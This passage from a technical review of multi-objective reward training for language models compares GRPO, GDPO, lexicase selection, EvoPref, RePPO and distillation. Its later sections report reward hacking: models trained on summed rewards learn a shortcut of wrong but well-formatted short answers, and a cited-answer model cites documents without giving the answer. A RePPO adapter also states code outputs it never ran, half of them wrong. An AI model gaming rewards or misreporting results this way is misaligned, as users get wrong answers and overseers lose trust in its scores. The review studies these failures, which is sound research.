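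The optimiser pushes this specialist down relative to the generalist, a stronger effect than when the two tie. In a group of one specialist and three generalists, the specialist's advantage is negative. The natural gradient preserves the ratio between tied modes, but here it would make the specialist exponentially less common because the specialist scores lower. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the specialist would keep only about 7% of its starting frequency relative to the generalist. This loss comes from the objective itself, unlike the drift between equally good modes.

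Whether the loss matters depends on how people use the model. If they see one answer and care equally about all three components, the generalist is the better answer. If a search procedure draws many answers and selects or combines them, the specialists may be more useful. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that this can hold even when the final weights are known in advance, because a response that scores badly under those weights may contain part of a solution that later scores well. Their claim is about search, so analysing weighted sums cannot establish whether it is true.

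### Answers that no weighted sum selects

Some Pareto-optimal answers are unsupported, meaning that for every choice of weights, some other answer has a higher weighted sum. The moderate program that scored 0.49 on both components is an example, as is an answer scoring [0.4, 0.4] when the alternatives score [1, 0] and [0, 1].

On a graph of the two scores, the straight line between the two specialists passes through [0.5,0.5]. The answer [0.4,0.4] lies below this line and is unsupported, whereas [0.6,0.6] would lie above it and be supported. A fixed sum can therefore reject both supported answers, which would win under other weights, and unsupported answers, which would not win under any.

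Unsupported answers arise only when at least one component is graded. If every component is pass-or-fail, one can put all the weight on the tests that a given Pareto-optimal program passes, which gives it a perfect score. A program with different results could match that score only by passing all of those tests and at least one more, which would contradict Pareto-optimality. The problem can therefore occur with components such as F1, readability or the share of tests passed, but not with separate pass-or-fail test cases.

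For any unsupported answer, some mixture of supported answers has an average score at least as high on every component. For example, choosing between [1,0] and [0,1] with equal probability gives an average vector of [0.5,0.5], which beats [0.4,0.4] on both components. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that such a mixture always exists. Under each weighting, some supported answer scores at least as well as the unsupported one. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single mixture scores at least as well under all weightings, and therefore on every component.

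Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, reach a similar conclusion about whole policies. Maximising weighted sums with positive weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose at random, but it misses some if each policy must always make the same choice in the same situation. A language model normally samples its answers, so the first result seems to apply.

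However, a person who asks one question receives one answer, not the average. If an answer is only as useful as its weaker component, every answer from the mixture is worth 0, even though the mixture's average vector would score 0.5. An answer with rewards [0.4,0.4] is worth 0.4. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes the scalarized expected return, which scores the average vector, from the expected scalarized return, which averages the scores of individual outcomes. The two are equal for weighted sums but generally differ for other scoring rules.

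Training is also unlikely to converge to the even mixture. With equal weights, [1,0] and [0,1] both score 0.5, so any split between them is optimal, including one that drops a specialist entirely. Qiu and colleagues point out that a weighted sum cannot distinguish between such policies. The softmax gradient can then widen any initial gap in probability between the two specialists.

Tchebycheff scalarization can select the moderate answer. It measures how far a response falls short of the best available score on each component and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. Training then tries to minimize the largest weighted shortfall. With weights of 0.5, this is 0.3 for [0.4,0.4] and 0.5 for each specialist. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights in this rule reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, random or not. But they apply the rule to average scores, where the even mixture beats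 [0.4,0.4] with a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25. To favour the moderate answer over the mixture, a developer would have to apply the rule to each response separately.

Results from small simulated tasks suggest that Tchebycheff scalarization has a real but limited advantage over weighted sums. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both methods on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The paper reports that Tchebycheff scalarization found several solutions in the region where weighted sums perform poorly, but that both methods failed to retain some solutions they had found during learning. Pareto Q-learning, which stores vectors instead of a single score, found most of the solutions.

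### The component with the largest spread

The weights in a sum do not fully determine how much each component influences training, because GRPO responds to differences within a group. A component on which all rollouts score alike has no effect on their advantages, whatever its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate the influence for very large groups. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

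σ_i / σ

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the component and σ is that of the sum. In their example, two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

A component that few rollouts satisfy has a small spread even if it is on the same scale as the others. A pass-or-fail component that a fraction p of rollouts satisfy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.1 when p is 1%. If two components with these pass rates are uncorrelated, their correlations with the advantage are again about 0.98 and 0.20. A rollout that satisfies the rare component still gains a full point, but the common component accounts for most of the differences in total reward between rollouts.

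A large spread may also be mostly noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 actions, each with a hidden value. They used three reward components, each equal to this value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first component from the second. GRPO, with eight samples per group, learned slowly or not at all on the second and third components. All three components have the same best action on average, so the simulation shows how a noisy component can hinder learning from a more precise one, but does not test a conflict between goals.

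The standard deviation of the summed reward also scales the whole group's update. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of three components accounts for about 91% of the variance of the sum. The method replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's denominator with a number that depends only on the correlations between components. This scales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it cannot reorder the rollouts or separate two specialists with equal sums.

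### One group under two rules

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each component separately and adds the results afterwards. For rollout j, the advantage is

A_j = Σ_i w_i (r_ij − mean_i) / std_i

where r_ij is the rollout's score on component i, mean_i and std_i are the mean and standard deviation of that component in the group, and w_i is its weight. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the same rule with equal weights. Liu and colleagues added the weights and a final normalisation across the training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components.

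In this example, four programs for the list-maximum task are scored on two pass-or-fail components, one for odd contents and one for long lists. Programs A and B handle only odd contents, C fails at both, and D handles only long lists. The table uses equal weights of 1 and omits the batch step. Its figures are about 15% larger in magnitude than the earlier +0.5 and −1.5 for the same totals, because it uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts, instead of the sample standard deviation.

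| Program | Reward vector | Advantage, summed first | Odd contents, normalised | Long lists, normalised | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1,0] | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| B | [1,0] | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | [0,0] | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| D | [0,1] | +0.58 | −1.00 | +1.73 | +0.73 |

When GRPO adds the components first, A, B and D all have a total of 1 and receive the same advantage. Under GDPO, D receives more because it is the only program that handles long lists. If a fraction p of the group satisfies a pass-or-fail component, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each rollout that satisfies the component therefore receives

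(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

and each of the others receives −√(p/(1 − p)). The reward for success is 1 when half the group succeeds, 1.73 when one rollout in four does, and 2.65 when one in eight does.

This bonus only partly makes up for rarity. Multiplying it by p, the fraction of rollouts that receive it, gives √(p(1 − p)), compared with p(1 − p) for an unnormalised component. When p falls from 50% to 1%, the normalised total falls by a factor of about 5 and the unnormalised total by a factor of about 25, but both approach zero as p does. A component that no rollout in the group satisfies contributes nothing with or without normalisation.

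The bonus also disappears in some groups that contain a rare specialist. If another [1,0] program replaces C, three programs handle odd contents and only D handles long lists. All four totals are 1, so the summed rule gives every program zero. Under GDPO, D receives −1.73 for odd contents and +1.73 for long lists, while the other three each receive +0.58 and −0.58, so every program again gets zero. The two components also cancel in a group of three with the vectors [1,0], [1,0] and [0,1], which Liu and colleagues cite as a case in which GDPO gives non-zero advantages.

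The cancellation occurs because dividing by the standard deviation within a group is the same as choosing a weight for each component, so GDPO computes a weighted sum whose weights change from group to group. If 75% of rollouts satisfy one component and 25% satisfy the other, the two components have the same standard deviation and so the same weight, and the specialists tie again. With three components, the tie can break. In a group of two [1,0,0] programs, one [0,1,0] and one [0,0,1], GDPO gives the first two −0.15 each and the other two +0.15 each, while the summed rule gives all four zero.

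GDPO can penalise a rare specialist more than the summed rule does. Suppose a group of eight contains four [1,0] programs, three [1,1] programs and one [0,1] program. The summed rule gives the [1,0] and [0,1] programs an advantage of −0.77 each. GDPO gives the [1,0] programs −0.62 and the [0,1] program −1.65, because the [0,1] program fails a component that all the others pass. Between a [1,0] and a [0,1] program, GDPO gives the higher advantage to the one that passes the component whose pass rate is further from 50% in either direction.

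Because GDPO is a weighted sum within each group, it also cannot give an unsupported answer the highest advantage in its group. In a group of [1,0], [0,1] and [0.4,0.4], the moderate answer receives −0.32 and each specialist +0.16. Equalising the components also gives a component that varies only because of measurement noise as much influence as a reliable one. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO outperforms GRPO on most of their benchmarks, but the formula does not specifically protect specialists.

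### Four methods called "multi-objective"

Researchers use "multi-objective" for methods that treat the reward vector in quite different ways. GDPO, for example, normalises each reward component separately when calculating the advantage, but still combines them into one number per rollout.

Other methods change the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, raise the weights of components that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. A specialist that scores poorly under one weighting may score well under a later one, if the policy still produces it. Drawing new random weights at each step does not by itself preserve variety. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues show that a single answer's expected reward under random weights equals its reward under the average weights, so the objective is again a fixed weighted sum.

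A policy can also be conditioned on the weights, meaning that it receives them as part of its input. Training then rewards answers that suit those weights, so a request that puts all the weight on long lists should produce a different program from one that puts it all on odd contents. The policy can therefore retain supported specialists, but users must request them through the weights, and unsupported answers remain out of reach if the score is a weighted sum. In simulated resource-allocation problems, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that such a policy could still converge to local optima and miss parts of the Pareto front. Liu and colleagues use "conditioning" differently, for a rule that gives one reward only if another has reached a threshold, such as a length reward that only correct answers can receive.

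Methods of the fourth kind reward a set of answers together. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have the policy write several answers in one rollout, take the highest score among them under each of many random weightings of the reward components, and average those scores. With two components and all weightings equally likely, a pair of answers with rewards [1,0] and [0,1] scores 0.75 on average, while a pair that both have rewards [1,0] scores 0.5. The optimiser still receives one number per rollout, but that number depends on whether the answers complement each other.

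## Experiments with populations: selection on totals against selection case by case

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, choose some as parents, and alter copies of them to make the next generation. A researcher can change the rule for choosing parents without changing anything else, so these algorithms allow a direct comparison between selection on summed scores and selection on separate components. Most of the evidence concerns specialists, but some of the methods also protect rare modes.

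### Niching and fitness sharing

Niching is based on the ecological idea that a species competes mostly with others that need the same resources. Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species with identical needs cannot coexist for long, so species that live side by side tend to use different resources. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) applies this principle to machine learning.

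Fitness sharing, a simple form of niching, divides a solution's reward by the number of similar solutions in the population. Suppose 90 of 100 programs for the list-maximum task filter out the text and 10 keep a running maximum, and all earn a reward of 1. With sharing, each filtering program gets 1/90, or about 0.011, and each running-maximum program gets 1/10. If the algorithm draws parents in proportion to these rewards, each strategy supplies half the parents, because each strategy's rewards add up to 1 (90 × 1/90 and 10 × 1/10).

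Sharing also keeps strategies that earn somewhat less. If filtering earned 0.6 and the running maximum 0.5, the population would settle at about 55 to 45. Without sharing, the ratio of filtering to the running maximum would grow by a factor of 1.2 every generation, or 38-fold over 20 generations. But sharing keeps poor solutions too. A third strategy that earned only 0.1 would hold about 8% of the population.

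The definition of "similar" decides which solutions benefit. If the algorithm groups programs by strategy, it protects the running maximum. If it groups them by reward vector, filtering and the running maximum fall into the same group because both pass every test. The rarer strategy can then disappear by chance.

Li's model of competition leads to the same division. If k learners compete for one prize of value V, each can expect V/k, minus a cost, so a learner gains by moving to a niche with fewer rivals, which spreads learners out. Li concludes that two learners can never stably share a niche when learners outnumber niches, but the proof miscounts the rivals a moving learner would meet. With five learners and four equal niches, at least two must share a niche. If only two do, neither gains by moving, because it would have to share the new niche too.

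### How lexicase selection works

Lexicase selection makes fitness sharing's similarity measure unnecessary by looking at test cases one at a time. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, describe the procedure for choosing one parent:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the test cases.
2. Keep only the programs with the best result on the first case.
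3. Keep only the best of those on the next case, and continue in the same way.
4. Stop when one program remains. If several remain after the last case, pick one of them at random.

The algorithm reshuffles the cases for every parent. The table shows how often it would choose each of four programs for the list-maximum task.

| Program | Text | Empty list | Nested list | Very long list | Total | Chosen by highest total | Chosen by lexicase |
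|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful but slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| B: some checks, slow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| C: other checks, slow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| D: fast, no checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 25% |

If the very long list comes first, only D survives, so D becomes a parent in a quarter of the shuffles despite having the lowest total. If the nested list comes first, A and C survive. Both fail the very long list and pass the text case, so both remain until the empty list removes C. B and C never become parents, even though their totals are higher than D's, because A passes every case they pass and more.

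D's copies together supply that 25% of parents whether they make up a thousandth of the population or half of it. In general, a program that is the only one to pass one of N cases becomes a parent at least 1/N of the time, however badly it does on the rest. Under a policy gradient, by contrast, a behaviour's expected update shrinks as its probability falls.

*Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) approximates lexicase selection probabilities with a formula that resembles fitness sharing. The formula gives each case an equal share of the total probability and splits that share among the programs that are best on the case, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best. Suppose one program passes cases 1 and 2 and another passes cases 1, 3 and 4. The exact probability of choosing the first program is one third, and the approximation gives 35%, whereas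 selection on totals would never choose it. The approximation is useful because computing the exact probabilities is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

### The specialist hypothesis

Researchers already knew that lexicase selection often solved more problems than selection on totals, and one successful run suggested why. Helmuth and colleagues describe this run, in which a population evolved a program to replace spaces with line breaks. The first generation with any solutions had 45, all from the same parent. The parent's total error was in the worst quarter of its generation, and the grandparent's was close to the worst in its own. The 2019 paper tested the hypothesis, based on this observation, that lexicase selection works well partly because it selects specialists.

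The experiment used eight introductory programming problems, populations of 1,000 programs and up to 300 generations. In earlier work, lexicase selection had solved some of these problems in more than 75 of 100 runs and others in about 25. The comparison method was tournament selection, which draws seven programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total error. A parent can come from the worse half of the population only if all seven programs do, which has a probability of 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. The observed rate was 3.3% because many programs had tied totals. Lexicase selection picked parents from the worse half 7.9% of the time.

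To test whether those parents mattered, the researchers filtered them out by ranking the population by total error before each round of selection and keeping only the best 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Under lexicase selection, stricter filters led to significantly fewer successful runs on all eight problems. Under tournament selection, none of the eight showed a significant relationship between the strictness of the filter and the number of successful runs. Even keeping only the best 10% made no significant difference to tournament selection on seven of the problems.

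This is good evidence that lexicase selection depends on programs with poor totals, but weaker evidence about why, because the filter also shrinks the pool of possible parents from 1,000 to as few as 100. The tournament runs don't rule out an effect of pool size, because tournaments already take more than half of their parents from the top 10%. Removing the same number of programs at random would have been a better control. The filter also reduced the variety of behaviours in most populations, so the loss of variety may explain part of the effect. But on one problem, moderate filtering increased variety and success still fell.

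The experiment shows that specialists are useful as parents. A finished solution has to pass every test, so it cannot be a specialist, and Helmuth and colleagues leave open how evolution combines specialists into such a program. Their result supports the argument of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues that a low-scoring answer can help a search that continues afterwards, but it gives no reason to keep specialists in a model whose users see one answer.

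### Where case-by-case selection fails

Lexicase selection relies on ties. With pass-or-fail tests, many programs usually survive the first case, and later cases can separate them. With continuous errors, two programs rarely have exactly the same result, so usually only one survives the first case. A program with an error of 0.010 on that case eliminates one with an error of 0.011, even if the second is far better on every other case.

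Helmuth and colleagues give an extreme example, in which programs meant to compute x₁² − x₂ are tested on three inputs. A generalist has errors of 7, 12 and 8.5. A specialist has errors of 103, 1,000,000 (a penalty for failing to run) and 0.01. In a population of just these two, lexicase selection would choose the specialist a third of the time. The specialist's near-perfect result might come from a useful idea or from coincidence, and lexicase selection does not distinguish between them. A variant, epsilon-lexicase, depends less on tiny differences because it keeps every program whose error is within a set margin of the best.

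Lexicase selection also puts compromise solutions at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues restate a theorem by La Cava and colleagues that lexicase selection chooses only Pareto-optimal solutions that are the best in the population on at least one case. Suppose three programs score [1,0], [0,1] and [0.6,0.6] on two cases. An equal-weight sum always chooses the third over the two specialists, whereas lexicase selection never does. Lexicase selection would still never choose the third program if it scored [0.4,0.4] instead, so it does not solve the problem of unsupported answers.

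Small populations lose specialists by chance. Suppose there are 100 cases, and a different specialist is the only program to pass each one. Each selection then has a 1% chance of picking a given specialist. The chance of never picking it is about 0.004% over 1,000 selections, but it rises to 61% over 50 selections and 92% over eight, the size of a small GRPO group. Lexicase selection must therefore select many more parents than there are cases to protect every specialist reliably.

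Lexicase selection does not help preserve a rare mode that passes the same tests as a common one. Programs that filter and programs that keep a running maximum would tie on every case, so lexicase would choose between them at random.

Quality-diversity search can protect such modes because it separates the description of behaviour from the reward. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring solution found in each. A descriptor for "uses a running variable" would put the two list programs in different cells, so they would never compete. The researcher has to choose the descriptors in advance, and the number of cells grows quickly as descriptors are added. Four descriptors with ten intervals each give 10,000 cells, which takes a lot of computing resources if every cell holds a neural network.

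### EvoPref: evolving adapters on three scores

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes populations of language models more practical because it leaves the original model fixed and trains only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each variant. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved such adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. Each adapter received three scores: helpfulness according to a reward model, harmlessness according to a safety classifier, and honesty on 100 questions from a truthfulness test.

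EvoPref maintains 32 adapters for 50 generations and makes new ones by adding random changes and sometimes averaging two parents. It ranks adapters by Pareto-optimality and breaks ties in favour of those with fewer neighbours in the space of scores, a niching rule called crowding distance. A separate archive divides the three scores into a grid of 1,000 cells and keeps at most one adapter in each. The archive held 187 adapters on average at the end of a run.

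The paper claims that EvoPref discovers 18% more preference categories than gradient-based training and has a 47% lower collapse rate. Both are relative differences from ORPO, the best gradient baseline on these measures. Coverage was 82.5% versus 70.0%, and the collapse rate was 11.0% versus 20.6%. The figures are medians over 30 runs per method, each with a budget of 48 GPU-hours.

The "categories" are 50 clusters of prompts, and a cluster counts as covered if accuracy on it exceeds 60%. Coverage therefore measures competence on different kinds of input. It doesn't count different answers to the same prompt, and the clusters are not chosen for rarity.

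Guo and colleagues do not say whether they scored one adapter, an average or the whole archive when they compared EvoPref with the gradient baselines. Each baseline produces one model, while EvoPref produces more than a hundred. If one successful adapter were enough to cover a cluster, EvoPref would have many more chances. They chose the 60% threshold so that a guessing model would pass it less than 5% of the time, but with 20 independent guessers, at least one would pass 64% of the time if each passed 5% of the time. The collapse rate, the share of prompts whose responses follow nearly the same template, has a similar problem, because responses from different adapters may differ even if each adapter always repeats itself.

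The reported numbers also don't fit the stated definition. With 50 clusters, one run's coverage must be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs must be a whole-number percentage. Medians of 82.5% and 67.1% (for DPO, another baseline) imply further averaging that the paper does not describe. The paper also says a formula predicts coverage of about 80%, but the stated values give 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

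Comparisons among the evolutionary methods are more informative, although the way archives are scored may affect them too. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that selected on a weighted sum of the three scores, reached 72.5% coverage. EvoPref reached 70.0% without crowding distance and 71.2% without the archive. Pareto ranking alone was therefore no better than the weighted sum, and most of EvoPref's advantage depended on its two niching mechanisms, crowding distance and the archive.

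The gradient baselines (DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO) learn from stored human preference judgements, not by reinforcement learning on sampled answers, so the results do not show how a population would compare with GRPO. EvoPref's small lead in quality also calls for caution, because the same safety classifier guided selection and scored the final safety test, and the 100 honesty questions were part of the final truthfulness test.

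### RePPO: policies that repel each other

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a small population by reinforcement learning and push its members apart. Their method, RePPO, starts from this objective:

Σ f_i − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i f_j) · exp(−d_ij² / ℓ²)

Here f_i is the quality of policy i, d_ij is the distance between the behaviours of policies i and j, and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. Two policies of quality 1 have a combined value of 2 if they behave very differently, but only 1 if they behave identically. Fitness sharing gives the same values in both cases.

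The objective stops resembling fitness sharing in larger groups. Three identical policies of quality 1 have a combined value of 3 − 3 = 0, and four have a combined value of 4 − 6 = −2, so the objective improves when four or more identical policies all get worse. With five identical policies, the exact gradient multiplies each policy's task reward by 1 − 4/2 = −1. In a simulated walking task, training with the exact formula gave a mean score of 0, compared with 6,200 for RePPO. RePPO avoids the problem by always giving the task reward a weight of 1 and limiting the strength of the repulsion.

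Hedayatian and colleagues trained five language-model adapters on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They measured behaviour by four features of correct solutions: the amount of code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and list-style formatting. For the baseline, they trained five adapters independently with the same settings. The last column of the table gives the effective number of distinct styles in the population, out of a maximum of 5.

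| Model | Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 40 attempts | Effective styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | independent | 42.3% | 71.3% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePPO | 41.3% | 71.5% | 1.85 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | independent | 56.0% | 79.3% | 1.03 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | RePPO | 55.0% | 79.1% | 2.57 |

Five adapters trained independently all wrote in nearly the same style. Training with RePPO gave the adapters different styles but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The RePPO population solved no more problems in 40 attempts, and Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that its members differed mostly in presentation. On a seating-arrangement problem, every member of the Qwen3 population used the same method.

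One of the styles was undesirable. A Qwen3 adapter added Python code to 92% of its solutions and then wrote the output itself, since it had no way to run the code. Only half of the stated outputs matched what the code would have printed. The code descriptor measured whether a solution contained code, so repulsion produced code whether or not it helped.

The same method found a useful strategy in video games, where the descriptors captured strategy. Independently trained policies for Seaquest, a submarine game, all patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO's descriptors included depth, and in four of five runs its best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy. RePPO's best score averaged 3,382, compared with 1,907 for independent training. A descriptor for proof method might similarly help in mathematics, but the language model experiments did not test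 one.

### Distilling specialists into one model

A developer can train specialists separately and then teach their abilities to a single student model. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, tried this with a 30-billion-parameter model. The student writes its own solution to a problem, and a chosen specialist provides its probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

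The method checks a rollout against each component in order of priority and takes the correction from the specialist for the first check the rollout fails. In the larger experiment, the order was correct answers, correct reasoning, verification, efficiency and conciseness. The method also removes any part of the correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist.

Lexicographic routing is close to the opposite of lexicase selection. Lexicase selection shuffles its cases, so each of five components would come first 20% of the time. Lexicographic routing uses a fixed order in which the first component always takes precedence, and Jang and colleagues warn that the specialists for later components may rarely teach. If 71% of rollouts were correct and half passed each later check, only 9% would reach the conciseness check.

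Jang and colleagues measure retained gain, the fraction of the best specialist's improvement over the starting model that the student keeps. A negative value means the student is worse than the starting model. The table compares the student with three alternatives: using the top-priority specialist alone, averaging the weights of all four specialists, and assigning teachers to rollouts at random.

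| Component, in priority order | Distilled student | Top specialist alone | Averaged weights | Random teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.6% | 100% | 31.4% | −53.7% |
| Correct reasoning | 88.6% | 100% | 51.6% | −2.0% |
| Verification | −6.8% | 7.7% | −2.3% | −39.6% |
| Efficiency | −2.4% | −8.9% | 28.7% | 53.8% |
| Conciseness | 28.0% | 13.0% | 40.2% | 75.6% |
| Mean | 39.6% | 42.4% | 29.9% | 6.8% |

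The student distilled from four specialists kept most of the two highest-priority gains, as intended, but lost the gains in verification and efficiency. Its average was slightly below that of the top specialist alone. In an experiment with only two specialists, the student did better, keeping all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. But the specialist for accuracy and reasoning already had 39.2% of the conciseness gain, so distillation added only 7.7 percentage points.

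Small differences in accuracy produce large differences in these percentages. In the four-specialist experiment, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.8%, and the retained gain of 90.6% has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Jang and colleagues repeated only the two-specialist experiment with different training seeds, and its mean retained gain ranged from 81% to 95% across three runs.

Retained gain is also a poor measure of separate modes because it compares average scores. A student could do well by giving one moderately good kind of answer every time.

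### What carries over to a single policy

The rule for giving credit can carry over to reinforcement learning. An algorithm can reward the best rollout on each component or divide reward among similar rollouts, as later experiments with niching inside one policy and with Vector Policy Optimization do. Such a rule can change the advantage of a rare specialist rollout, but only if the policy samples it.

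A population stores each program separately, whereas a policy produces all its responses from the same weights. In a population, the algorithm tests even a single specialist among 1,000 programs every generation, and changing another program leaves the specialist intact. In a policy, a rare specialist response is missing from most training groups, and training that strengthens other responses can make it rarer still.

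One set of weights could hold most of the gains in accuracy, correct reasoning and verification. The verification specialist trained by Jang and colleagues had 80% of the best gain in accuracy, 124% of the gain in correct reasoning and the full gain in verification. The student's failure to combine the three may therefore be due to the distillation procedure. The same specialist was much worse than the starting model on efficiency and conciseness, so those components may involve a real conflict.

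The experiments also differ in what they select. Helmuth and colleagues selected individual programs, which correspond to single answers. EvoPref selects adapters by their average scores over many prompts, and an adapter can score well on average while giving the same kind of answer to a prompt every time. The adapters in a population may therefore differ from one another without any of them giving varied answers. To get different answers, a user would then have to query several adapters or know which one suits the request.

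Keeping separate adapters takes little storage because each RePPO adapter for Qwen3 has 34.9 million parameters, about 2% of the model's size. Training or evaluating them is more demanding.

| Method | Models at the end | Training or search per run |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicase selection of programs | 1,000 small programs | up to 300 generations, about 300,000 programs |
| EvoPref | about 187 adapters | 50 generations of 32 adapters, 1,600 evaluations, 48 GPU-hours |
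| RePPO for language models | 5 adapters | 100 iterations for each adapter, 512,000 sampled solutions in total |
| Specialists and distillation | 1 model | 7 candidate specialists at 300 steps each, then 40 or 80 steps for the student |

Jang and colleagues trained each of their ordinary multi-reward baselines for 300 steps. Their seven specialists needed seven times as many, 2,100 steps in total, before distillation began, and the final student used at most four of the specialists.

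## Language model experiments with summed rewards

When a language model trains on a weighted sum of rewards, the easier components often improve while a harder one, usually correctness, declines. The experiments that track components separately mainly concern specialists, such as correct answers that break a format rule, and rarely measure how many kinds of correct answer survive.

### A rising sum and falling accuracy

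Yuan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using GRPO and three equally weighted reward components. The accuracy component was 1 for a correct final answer. The format component was 1 if the response had a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The length component was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and dropped to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards therefore rose by about 0.70 combined, roughly four times the fall in accuracy. Responses became much shorter, and the reward vector [0,1,1], given to a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements, quickly became dominant.

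A response that met all three requirements still had the highest summed reward, 3. But the [0,1,1] shortcut scored 2, while a correct answer that failed on format and length scored 1. As the shortcut spread, correct answers became scarce in the training groups. If every rollout had the same chance of being correct, about 9% of groups of eight would have contained no correct answer at step 35, and 47% at step 40. Such groups give no direct signal in favour of accuracy.

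The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model. The first three columns give accuracy (%) on sets of competition problems, from easiest to hardest. The last two give average format and length scores, from 0 to 100. PPO is an older algorithm that uses a second model's estimate of the expected reward instead of comparing rollouts within a group.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Format | Length |
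|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted twice as heavily | 80.2 | 45.4 | 12.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights (AMRP) | 86.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 84.6 | 53.0 | 20.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 86.4 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

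With equal weights, GRPO made the model much worse at mathematics, although it raised the sum of the average accuracy, format and length scores from 138 to 226 out of 300. The equal weights were meant to maximise this sum, and the adaptive weights reached only 200. But weighting accuracy twice as heavily reached 240.

Equal weights did not always reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started out weaker, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% on average across the three benchmarks, although its AIME accuracy fell from 0.6% to zero. Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with one reward component for correctness and one for citations. On the ELI5 dataset, the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 38.9 to 71.7, while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. On ASQA, both scores rose. In one example of the shortcut, the model cited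 the relevant document and fluently described a government department but never gave the name the question asked for.

### Adaptive weights and their cost

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, recalculates the weights during training using three signals. Relative shortfall measures how far a component's average is below the mean of all the components' averages. Volatility is the component's standard deviation divided by its average. Recent progress is the latest change in the component's running average. The weight of component i is

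w_i = K · S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

where K is the number of components. With the settings for mathematics, S_i = softplus(5 × shortfall), V_i = 1 + volatility and P_i = softplus(−5 × progress). The softplus function, log(1 + e^x), turns any number into a positive one. Components that lag behind, vary a lot or stop improving gain weight, and the effects multiply.

Suppose accuracy, format and length are pass-or-fail rewards with steady averages of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95. AMRP would give accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.07 each. The [0,1,1] shortcut would then score 0.13, and a correct answer that failed on format and length would score 2.87.

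In the table, scores are about 24 points lower on format and 25 points lower on length than with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so responses more often reach the token limit before they close the answer block. On AIME, only 43% of the AMRP model's responses had the required format.

The evidence that AMRP prevents the loss of accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it improves on the starting model. The AIME test has 30 problems, each repeated 32 times. The repeats add little information because the model always chooses its most probable next token. Compared with the starting model, the model trained with equal weights solved about six fewer problems, and the one trained with AMRP solved about two more. Across 12 combinations of AMRP settings, AIME accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 33.3%. Half ended below the starting model's 26.0%,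 but all were far above the 6.8% reached with equal weights.

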